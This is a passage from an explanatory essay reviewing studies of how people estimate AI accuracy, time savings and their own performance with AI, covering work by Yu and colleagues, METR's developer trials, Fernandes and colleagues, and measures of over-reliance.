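The people who delegated photographs knew how accurate the AI was, but users of a language model usually have to infer this from the few things they have seen it do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* calls this inference the human generalization function, which describes how someone who has seen a model answer one question revises their belief about whether it will answer another.

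The paper's argument starts from how well a model performs on the work people actually give it:

Performance in use = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here *f* is the model and *x* is a question. *h* is the share of the person's requests that are that question, and *t* is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 otherwise. A standard test fixes the mix of questions in advance, but in ordinary use the mix depends on what people believe the model can do, so it can change when the model changes.

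As a result, a better model can perform worse in use. The paper describes one hypothetical model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose a user has 30 questions of each type. The user sees that the first model can do only arithmetic, gives it those 30 questions and gets 30 right answers. The user sees the second model succeed at multivariable calculus, assumes it can do all mathematics and gives it all 90 questions. It gets 60 right and 30 wrong. If a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good, the user is worse off with the better model.

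To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked them how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed people how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change it. They collected 18,972 responses covering 79 kinds of task. A program could predict from the wording of the questions when people would change their estimates, so people must generalise in fairly consistent ways.

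The finding that larger models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences came from combining these predictions with the models' real answers. In those cases, people should delegate only what they are nearly sure the model can do, and after a short interaction they too readily felt that sure about the largest models. But the survey didn't tell people which model they were judging, and they never gave a model any work of their own. The result shows what would happen if people acted on the beliefs they reported, and some would surely be more careful when delegating an important email than when answering a survey.

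### When the model changes

People's beliefs about an AI also carry over from one kind of task to another. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, the AI had a different, fixed accuracy in each of the three tasks. People who finished one task believing that the AI was 10 points more accurate began the next believing it was 3 to 4 points more accurate. The researchers had set the accuracies separately, but carryover is reasonable up to a point because a system that is good at one thing is often good at others.

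Within each task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but about half as much as they should have. The standard for how much they should have revised them came from Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on new evidence. One common version treats a person's starting belief as if it came from a number of earlier attempts:

New belief = (earlier successes + new successes) ÷ (earlier attempts + new attempts)

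This example uses invented figures to show what could happen when a model improves. A new user expects half of an AI's drafts to be good, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen 10 drafts, 5 of them good. They then see 10 drafts from the new model, 9 of them good. Their estimate should rise to 14 ÷ 20, or 70%, but would reach only 60% if they moved half as far as they should. An experienced user has seen 90 drafts from an older model, 45 of them good. After seeing the same 10 new drafts, their estimate should rise to 54 ÷ 100, or 54%, but would reach only 52% if they moved half as far.

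If the new model gets nine drafts in ten right, the experienced user's estimate is now further from the truth than the beginner's. The formula assumes that all the drafts came from an AI whose ability stays the same, so the experienced user should have given the old drafts much less weight once the model changed. But many people don't know when that happens, and the product's name may stay the same.

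It is uncertain whether people behave like this with fast-improving models, because Biswas and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy fixed within each task. There is some evidence that beliefs also lag when a system gets worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update made it perform worse. It also cites a study by Pareek and colleagues, who found that simply telling people about an update can help restore their trust after failures. Such a notice could encourage people to try again, but it doesn't show which tasks the new model does better.

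A more accurate belief doesn't necessarily change what people do, either. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants received extra information about an AI that classed cases as over or under 21. When the AI said "over 21", it was right 73.3% of the time. Participants with the information estimated this figure at 70.9% on average, closer than the 65.1% estimated by those without it. Yet both groups adjusted their own answers to the AI's recommendations in much the same way. An employee could likewise learn that the new model writes better emails and still treat its drafts as before.

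## Do people know how much time and effort AI saves them?

An employee may be right that a model would write a good email to a client but wrong about how long getting it will take. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well people make such time estimates. Their three studies had 2,691 participants in total and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model long since surpassed by later ones. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data.

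They chose tasks that take less than five minutes without help. Some were sums and spelling checks, and others were short pieces of writing, such as a message thanking a guest for coming to a birthday party or a review of a water bottle. Each of the 12 tasks had an easy version and a harder one, so a person might have to write one or five sentences about the bottle.

### Expected and actual savings

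In the second study, 600 people read the tasks without doing them and predicted how much time and effort each would take, alone and with help. The helper was an AI for some people and a highly intelligent stranger for others. A partly overlapping sample of 1,001 people then did the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with an AI chat window on the same page, and those with the window had to send at least one prompt per task. Effort is the average of five ratings, from 1 to 7, of things like mental demand and stress.

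| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

The actual saving of 7.5 seconds is small enough to be due to chance. On the easy versions, people took longer with AI (70 seconds) than without it (60 seconds).

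Yu and colleagues call the error about time the speedup illusion and the error about effort the offloading illusion. Let t stand for average time, E for average effort, H for working alone and A for working with AI, and let a hat mark a prediction. The two illusions are then:

t̂(H) − t̂(A) > t(H) − t(A)

Ê(H) − Ê(A) > E(H) − E(A)

People expect AI to save them more time and effort than it does. They were about right about how long working alone would take, but working with AI took twice as long as they expected, so t̂(A) < t(A). (The paper prints this inequality the other way round, but its figures clearly support this direction.) They were right about how easy working with AI would be, but overestimated the effort of working alone. They got about two thirds of the effort saving they expected and about an eighth of the time saving.

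To see where the time went, the researchers split it into three parts:

Time with AI = prompting + generating + reading and using the answer

In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, a companion study by the same team, prompting took 48.7 seconds, generating the answer took 2.9, and dealing with the answer took 37.6. A faster model would have saved these people very little time. Someone who imagines asking an AI may picture the answer appearing almost at once, which it does, and forget the work before and after. The prompting figure does overstate the time spent typing a request. The three parts add up to the whole task, so prompting must include reading the instructions, which people working alone also had to do.

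Reading the AI's answer can also take longer than writing the request. One task in the companion study asked people to construct an argument with the same logical form as an example. People expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took almost two minutes longer, which the researchers attributed to GPT-4o's long, technical answers.

Yu and colleagues suggest that people underestimate how long tasks take with AI because AI is new and they have no vivid memory of working with it. If so, frequent users should predict smaller time savings, but the companion study found no link between how often people used AI and how far off their estimates were. To explain the errors about effort, the researchers cite older findings that people expect unaided work to be harder than it turns out to be. This explanation seems plausible, but the studies didn't test it.

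The division between the two illusions is also weakest for writing. On writing and rewriting tasks, people underestimated the AI-assisted time by about 27 seconds and overestimated their own time by about 22 seconds, so nearly half of the error about time came from misjudging their own speed.

### Using AI more than people say they would

In the first study, 498 people each did four tasks and could choose whether to use the AI chat window. They used it on 47% of tasks, while the people who had only read the tasks said they would prefer to use AI on 33%. The gap was wider on the easy versions (38% against 20%) and narrower on the harder ones (57% against 46%). When the task was to think of another word for "enjoy", almost nobody who had only read it said they would use AI, but 54% of the people who did it used AI.

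Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't realise how much they use AI. Their comparison can't quite show this, because the two percentages come from separate groups, so nobody's forecast was compared with their own behaviour. The question was also about preference, and someone can prefer to do a task themselves while knowing that they often use AI for it. But the gap is a good reason to be careful with surveys like Lubars and Tan's, since what people say they want from AI may understate how much similar people use it when it's available.

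Their choices weren't blind, either. People used AI more on the harder versions, where it was more likely to save time.

### After a first use

The third study tested whether using AI teaches people how much time and effort it takes. Some of the 592 participants had to do two tasks with AI, some had to do two alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire instead. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Those who had started alone did not differ detectably from the control group, so using AI first seems to have increased later use, while practice without AI did not seem to reduce it.

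Starting with AI changed people's beliefs less than their behaviour. People generally agreed, correctly, that the easy tasks were faster to do alone. Those who had started with AI agreed about a third of a point less on a seven-point scale, but their views about effort did not differ from the others'.

Colombatto and colleagues, by contrast, found that receiving advice on two events did not affect people's confidence about the next one. The findings are compatible, because people can repeat a choice without changing their minds. One participant used AI for both tasks because they already had the chatbot open. Scarampi and Gilbert had seen the same persistence with reminders. Yu and colleagues' tasks were also short and followed one another within minutes, which makes it easy to carry on as before. They accept that inertia could explain their result and that they don't know how long it lasts.

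### Is this over-reliance?

Yu and colleagues warn of a loop in which using AI makes people misjudge it more, which leads them to use it again. Whether any of this is over-reliance depends on what people were trying to do, and several features of the studies make it hard to tell.

In the second study, people with AI did the same work in about the same time as people without it, but with clearly less effort, which is useful to someone who wants an easier half-hour. In the first study, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 against 1.99), and the paper treats this as evidence that AI saved no effort. But these people had chosen to use AI, perhaps because they found the tasks harder. The second study avoids this problem because it assigned people at random.

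Anyone who sent even one prompt counted as using AI, whatever their reason. One person who was asked to name an Olympic medallist typed "Is Simone Biles an Olympic medalist?", which checked an answer they already had in mind and would hardly have saved time. Others said they were curious what the AI would write. Their pay didn't depend on speed, so they had little reason not to try it.

The checking may also have improved the answers. Before comparing times, the researchers discarded incorrect or careless answers, which made up 4.7% of those from people working alone but only 2.3% of those from people with AI. Someone who cares more about accuracy than speed might sensibly spend an extra ten seconds for that improvement.

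Finally, the chat window adds delay because people have to describe the task in one box and put the answer in another. A tool that corrects spelling as people type avoids this delay. The extra ten seconds on easy tasks are specific to a setup in which people had to use GPT-4o in a chat window, even if they already knew the answer.

The finding that people misjudge time still holds, and it matters because both people who used AI and people who didn't often said they chose the quicker option. Someone who uses AI only to save time will sometimes make the wrong choice if their forecast is wrong by half.

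### Longer pieces of writing

AI saves much more time on writing that takes longer than a couple of minutes. The best-known evidence, now dated, comes from early 2023. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals two writing tasks from their own occupations, including press releases, short reports and delicate emails. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and 80% of that half went on to use it. The control group spent an average of 27 minutes on the second task. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, and experienced professionals who didn't know which texts involved AI graded its work higher.

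People saved this time largely by editing ChatGPT's text little or not at all. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who said they edited it were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting it in. Longer editing was not associated with better grades. The tasks suited this approach because they called for clear, fairly generic prose and did not require exact facts or knowledge of a particular client. Noy told MIT News that the benefit would be smaller in real work because prompting and fact-checking take time.

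Two months after the experiment, 42% of those who had been offered ChatGPT had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the control group. This resembles the carry-over that worries Yu and colleagues, and it lasted far longer. But most of these people had never used ChatGPT before and had just seen it save them a good deal of time, so many of them had probably learned, correctly, that it was useful.

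Newer studies have similar findings. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds that AI reliably speeds up professional, legal and academic writing. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do tasks of about 25 minutes, either alone or with one of 13 models. People with AI earned 81% more per minute before bonuses because they finished sooner, and their work was graded 3.9 out of 7, compared with 3.3 without AI. Each year of model progress cut task time by a further 8%, or about two minutes. For tasks that involved other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain in speed was too small to distinguish from chance. However, Merali allowed only text-based chatbots, and current agents can operate such software themselves.

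These trials show that AI saved time, but not whether people knew how much. For example, someone could finish a report in half the time and believe they had cut the time by 90%.

### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared people's beliefs about how much time AI saves them with measured times on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintain large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, averaging two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with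 AI built in, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

The researchers measured the effect as:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers forecast that AI would shorten their completion time by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had shortened it by 20%. AI had actually lengthened it by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. For a task that would take an hour without AI, they expected to need 46 minutes, believed afterwards that they had needed 48, and in fact needed 71. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had read a detailed description of the study, predicted time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

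With only 16 people, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, and the conditions favoured the humans because the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew things about the code that the AI did not. Their mistaken belief that AI had saved them time is harder to explain away, because they had spent weeks doing the tasks, while Yu and colleagues' forecasters hadn't done them. Perhaps the developers couldn't discover their mistake because people don't do the same task both with and without AI and compare the times. If AI also made the work less tiring, as it did on the small tasks, they may have thought it was faster because it felt easier.

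METR started a second trial with better tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers would no longer take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Holding back tasks may have affected the first trial too, since one participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had kept back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

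In the second trial, ten developers from the first took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) calls the data unreliable and thinks the true saving is probably larger, because the missing tasks are likely to be those on which AI helps most. This inference is reasonable, but it relies partly on the developers' own sense of where AI helps, and the first trial showed how wrong that sense could be. It also becomes harder to recruit people for such trials as they grow more convinced that AI saves them time.

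Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI saves people a lot of time, but it doesn't settle how well they judge the savings. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the work in 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported that people using Claude Fable 5 to make a program run faster needed 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

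Self-reports are higher than most of these figures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. The same people's median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week and truthfully report a huge saving, even though the project barely needed the dashboard. METR's own employees, who know the results of the first trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. According to the survey's report, the trial from early 2025 is the only known study that has compared believed and measured effects for the same people on the same measure. It is therefore unclear how much developers misjudge the effects of current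 models.

### Where AI starts to save time

Yu and colleagues leave it to future work to find how long a task must be before AI saves time, but their figures allow a rough guess for their own tasks. The easy versions took people 60 seconds alone and 10 seconds longer with AI. If half of the tasks were harder versions, the averages imply that these took about 127 seconds alone and that AI saved about 25 seconds. Assuming the time saved rises in a straight line between these two points, AI would start to save time on tasks that take around 80 seconds unaided.

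That number is too unreliable for planning a day's work. Even within the study, task length is a poor guide to how much time AI saves. AI saved 23 seconds on summarising a 50-word paragraph but added 22 seconds on the longer of two moral dilemmas. Its biggest saving, 89 seconds, came on a five-sentence review of a water bottle, which takes only a short request to get and which the writer can judge at a glance. If savings depended on length, METR's developers, with their two-hour tasks, should have saved far more time than people writing the review.

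Knowledge that the person has and the AI lacks probably matters more. Noy and Zhang's tasks came with everything needed to do them, whereas the developers' tasks depended on years of familiarity with the code. A third of the people who weren't using ChatGPT at work after Noy and Zhang's experiment said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked knowledge of their particular customers or products. Experience seems to reduce the savings too. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) estimates that the share of time saved is about two percentage points lower for workers with 20 more years of experience. It also finds savings on 90% of the 156 kinds of task it examined, averaging 1.9%. The few that took longer mainly involved physical coordination or handling customer complaints.

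The employee with the late project is close to that last case. Going by Noy and Zhang's averages, the email would take 27 minutes to write without AI and 16 minutes with it, with hardly any checking. AI would therefore save time only if the employee spent less than 11 minutes on work that Noy and Zhang's participants could skip, such as explaining last month's complaint to the AI, confirming the new delivery date and removing a discount that nobody has approved. A current model with access to the correspondence could find the complaint and the date itself, which would make a time saving much more likely, but the employee would still have to read the draft closely enough to notice the discount.

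## Do people know how well they did with AI?

If the employee misses the unapproved discount, they will probably think the email went well and be more willing to delegate the next one. When nobody else tells people how good the work is, their own judgment is the only feedback they get on whether delegating worked. The developers in METR's study misjudged speed even after weeks of work, and people can misjudge quality in the same way.

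### Twenty logic questions

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, published in a journal in 2025 as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. They gave 246 Americans 20 multiple-choice logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had a GPT-4o chat window beside the questions and had to send it at least one prompt per question. They rated their confidence after each answer and, at the end, estimated how many of the 20 they had got right using the AI.

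On average, participants got 13.0 questions right but thought they had got 16.5, an overestimate of 3.5 points that the paper rounds up to four. In an earlier study, 3,543 people answered the same questions without AI and averaged 9.5, so AI seems to have added about 3.5 points. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people using it.

A second study assigned 452 people to work either with AI or alone, and promised them 50 pence for an accurate estimate of their score.

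| | With AI | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers | 86% | 78% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 83% | 73% |

In the second study, people with AI again overestimated their scores by almost four points, but so did people without it. AI raised scores and estimates by similar amounts, so the error stayed about the same. These results don't support the claim in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) that AI use can distort people's ability to judge their performance. The first study did suggest a larger bias with AI, but it compared its participants with people whom other researchers had tested years earlier, so the second study is better evidence.

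Resolution, or how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, was poor in both groups. On the measure that Steyvers and colleagues used, where 0.5 is chance, it was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without. Confidence would therefore have been little help to someone choosing which answers to recheck.

The size of the overestimate depends on the model as well as on people. A current model would probably get nearly all of these questions right, so someone who relied on it and guessed that they had scored 17 out of 20 might be underestimating. Their guess would be closer to the truth, but they wouldn't be any better at judging their work.

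### AI literacy and the Dunning-Kruger effect

Fernandes and colleagues also found that people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence" (*AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT).

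The correlation is weak support for that conclusion, since it explains only about 4% of the differences between people. The literacy scores were also self-ratings. People who rate themselves generously will tend to claim both a good grasp of AI and a high test score, which alone could produce the correlation. If so, it should also appear among people who worked without AI, but the researchers didn't give that group the literacy questionnaire.

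Their other surprising result concerns the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate themselves the most, while those who do well often underestimate themselves. (Some researchers think that the effect is largely a statistical artefact.) Fernandes and colleagues tested for it with a model that has two main equations:

Share of questions a person gets right = Φ(θ)

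Share they believe they got right = Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ)

Here θ is skill, and Φ, the cumulative normal curve, converts it to a share between 0 and 1. The bias *b* moves everyone's belief up or down. The noise σ is larger when people know less about their own skill. When σ is above 1, it pulls beliefs toward the middle, so weak performers overestimate themselves and strong ones may underestimate themselves.

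In the first study, σ was 1.78 for people without AI and 1.01 for people with it. Under the model's estimates for people without AI, someone who gets 6 of the 20 questions right believes they got about 9, while someone who gets 17 right believes they got 15. Under the estimates for people using AI, someone with 6 right believes they got about 9, and someone with 17 right believes they got about 19. The effect disappeared in the sense that both people now overestimate themselves. The second study's results were similar.

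The usual link between skill and self-knowledge still appeared in the raw scores. The lowest-scoring group with AI overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7, so Dolan is wrong that low and high performers inflated their scores by similar amounts. The gap is partly because someone with 16 right answers out of 20 can overestimate by at most four points. AI also bunched the scores around 14, close to what GPT-4o got by itself. If most people submit roughly the AI's answers, their scores are a poor measure of who is good at logic, and the usual link is unlikely to survive.

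### The person's skill or the joint result?

People gave the estimate of 16.5 when asked about "using the AI", so it covered what they and GPT-4o achieved together. Overestimating that score doesn't mean they overrated their own skill at logic. Fernandes and colleagues asked separately, before and after the test, how many questions people would get right without AI. They said 11.6 both times, which is about two too high, so using AI doesn't seem to have raised their opinion of their own ability.

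Working through 20 questions with GPT-4o, without learning which answers were right, made people think better of it. Beforehand, they expected it to get about 16.5 right on its own, and afterwards they thought it had got 17.7. Its true average was 13.7, so their opinion seems to have moved further from the truth. The averages of people's estimates are rough, because the spread of the answers shows that some people must have entered numbers above 20. People also overestimated the joint score by about as much as they overestimated the AI's score, so perhaps they mostly judged the joint result by what they believed about the AI.

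An employee who gives the AI too much credit for a result will delegate too readily next time, while one who takes too much credit will keep work that the AI does better. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely on AI too little.

In eight experiments with 2,440 people, *Harder Than You Think* found that people judged their own contribution, as distinct from outside help, more accurately when the help came after a delay or when they had to choose to take it. By that reasoning, an employee who struggles with the apology before asking for help should have a better idea of what they can do alone than one whose email program finishes their sentences unasked.

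Maier and colleagues studied the skills people keep after using AI, and asked 704 people to predict their scores on a final test of six questions. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.9 questions, and those who had used it underestimated theirs by 0.5, but the differences between the study's five groups could have been due to chance. So using AI does not always make people overconfident.

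The effect may depend on which part of the work the AI does. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, varied how much help people had with remembering and judging information when making diagnostic decisions. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who had no help. People who offloaded only the judgement became overconfident, and those who offloaded both memory and judgement became underconfident.

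More help could lead to underconfidence because the word describes confidence relative to accuracy. If help with both made people more accurate than they realised, they could be underconfident without having lost any confidence. The first half of the paper's title, "accurate but not confident", fits this explanation. If the employee read the client's old emails and then asked an AI whether to offer a discount, they would be offloading only judgement, the arrangement that led to overconfidence.

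### Giving up "I don't know"

Before judging how good an answer is, a person has to decide whether they know enough to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this decision in five experiments with 3,132 people. (Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test* credits what appears to be the same study to Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, but its authors work in Paris, Rome and Milan.)

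Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI. The researchers picked questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often got most of them right.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with saved AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The drop was just as large when the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it. In a further experiment, people's confidence averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it.

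Accuracy fell because the study chose questions that the AI gets wrong, so we can't conclude from this that AI makes people less accurate in general. But people didn't use the AI only for questions they would otherwise have left unanswered. They gave more answers than the people without AI and still got fewer right, so some of them must have accepted a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right.

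The participants could have been delegating sensibly even though the AI's advice was wrong, because they didn't know that. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the bad advice rules this out, but someone whose AI is usually right has some reason to believe what it says about a turtle. When the researchers paid 10 cents for a right answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one, answering made sense for anyone with a better than 50% chance of being right. People with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so given what they believed, they were right to answer. In Nelson and Narens's terms, their control followed from their monitoring, and the error was in the monitoring. It cost them about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI.

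Money made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and more of their answers were right. In the two later experiments, where a reminder of the payments came with every question, people with AI declined to answer 7% or 8% of the questions instead of 1% or 2%, but people without AI declined about 40%. The researchers haven't tested what happens when the AI is usually right, in which case fewer "I don't know" answers would mostly be a good thing.

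### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people use the tool but keep thinking. Their three experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

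People could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each time with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the AI consulted it on about half the puzzles. They followed its advice 93% of the time when it was right and 80% when it was wrong.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Without AI | 45.8% |
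| With AI, when its answer was right | 71.0% |
| With AI, when its answer was wrong | 31.5% |

The 80% figure overstates how far people surrendered to the AI. Its wrong answers were ones that people often reach by themselves, so someone who reached the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's would count as having followed it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, but it doesn't show that people had stopped thinking, since they may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

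Average confidence was 65% without AI and 77% with it. Part of this rise was justified, because people with AI solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with about 45% for people without it. But their overconfidence was also higher, at about 26 points compared with about 20. This is some evidence that AI can make calibration worse, though the AI here made far more mistakes than people had reason to expect.

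In the third experiment, 450 people rated their confidence in each answer, and their confidence was no lower when the AI had been wrong. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out at once whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% among the others. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, we can't tell which helped. If it was the feedback, a writer can't count on the same protection, because someone who emails an apology doesn't find out at once whether it was wrong.

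### Koch's decoupling model

Without AI, the quality of an essay usually reflects how well its writer understands the subject. Koch proposes that AI separates quality from understanding, so a beginner's essay may read like an expert's. In Koch's model of "metacognitive decoupling", AI improves people's output much more than their understanding, they raise their opinion of themselves in line with the output, and their self-assessments become less accurate or fail to improve.

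None of the experiments in this section measured understanding, so they can't test the first of these claims. Koch bases that claim mainly on research into learning.

In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, AI raised people's scores by 3.6 points and their estimates of those scores by 3.5. This fits the claim that self-assessment follows output, but a well-calibrated person would also have raised their estimate by 3.6 points, because the question was about the score with AI. Koch's model requires people to mistake the AI's contribution for their own ability, and in the first study their estimates of what they could do alone didn't change. The film questions are harder for the model to explain, because people's answers got worse while their confidence more than doubled. It can explain this if people judge an answer by how good it looks. Koch suggests that fluent explanations produce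 false confidence, and cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in themselves moved toward the confidence an AI expressed and stayed there after the AI was removed.

The claim about calibration is hard to disprove, since a finding of no change also counts as support. Calibration got somewhat worse with Shaw and Nave's puzzles and much worse with the film questions, where the AI misled people by design. Fernandes and colleagues' second study found almost no difference, although Koch's summary of their work shows the gap between actual and estimated scores widening with AI. Cheatle and Banks's finding of underconfidence is harder to reconcile with the claim. Koch's model allows for different outcomes depending on where people's confidence comes from, but unless researchers can say in advance which source people will use, almost any result would fit it.

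This leaves the more modest idea that people who produce better work with AI don't automatically get better at judging it. Koch acknowledges that the evidence is narrow and that researchers need to replicate the findings in other kinds of work, including writing.

### From logic questions to writing

The results probably carry over best to the facts in a piece of writing. An employee who doesn't remember the new delivery date would normally look it up. If the AI's draft already contains a plausible date, they may never notice that they didn't know it, much as people stopped saying "I don't know" about the turtle. The film questions closely resemble this situation, except in how often the AI was wrong.

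The results from logic questions are much weaker evidence about how well people judge tone and structure. Writing should be easier to judge, because an employee can see that an apology is clumsy, while a wrong answer of "C" to a logic question doesn't look wrong. But the logic questions had an answer key, while an email's success depends on a reader whose reaction the employee has to imagine.

None of these experiments compared what writers think of their AI-assisted texts with what readers think of them, which would be the natural test. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* came closest. People in that study rated their confidence before and after writing plans for events, but GPT-4, not human readers, scored the plans. Noy and Zhang used human graders but didn't report whether the writers knew how good their texts were.

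A proper comparison would need each writer to produce several texts, some with AI and some without, and to predict how readers would rate each one. The texts written without AI are essential because they show whether writers overrate their work even without it. Suppose that writers expect 6 out of 7 for their AI-assisted emails and get 5, but also expect 5 for the emails they write alone and get 4. They overestimate both by one point, so their overconfidence can't be attributed to AI. Each email would also need several readers, because two clients can disagree about whether an apology is too submissive, and a writer can't be expected to predict a rating that depends on which client gives it.

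## How is over-reliance measured in writing?

Most measures of over-reliance come from experiments on questions with a right answer. In an invented example, a person decides whether each of 100 hotel reviews is genuine or fake. For each review, they give an answer, see an AI's answer, and then keep or change their own.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | What the person does | Right in the end |
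|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | Keeps the answer | 45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | Holds firm in 9 | 9 |
| | | 100 | | 66 |

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two ratios for scoring such results. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and their first answer was wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's is wrong.

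Relative AI reliance = 12 ÷ 30 = 40%

Relative self-reliance = 9 ÷ 15 = 60%

Someone who always knew which answer to believe would score 100% on both ratios. The ratios leave out the 55 cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases can't show which of the two the person relied on. The older scoring method includes them. It counts this person as following wrong advice in 16 of 25 cases, or 64%, although in ten of the 16 they had already given the same wrong answer. Both methods remain common. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used the ratios and ten used the older method.

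The two ratios need to be read together. The person in the table gave up 40% of their wrong answers when the AI disagreed, but also 40% of their right ones, so whether they switched didn't depend on who was right. Schemmer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had 100 people judge 16 hotel reviews with advice from a classifier (not a language model), using reviews chosen so that the classifier was right on half of them. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance 71.9%, which means that people gave up 29.6% of their wrong answers and 28.1% of their right ones when the classifier disagreed. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people were almost as likely to keep their answer when the advice was right. Another 99 people, who also saw which words had most affected the classifier's answer, did a little better, with ratios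 of 38.9% and 69.5%.

### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

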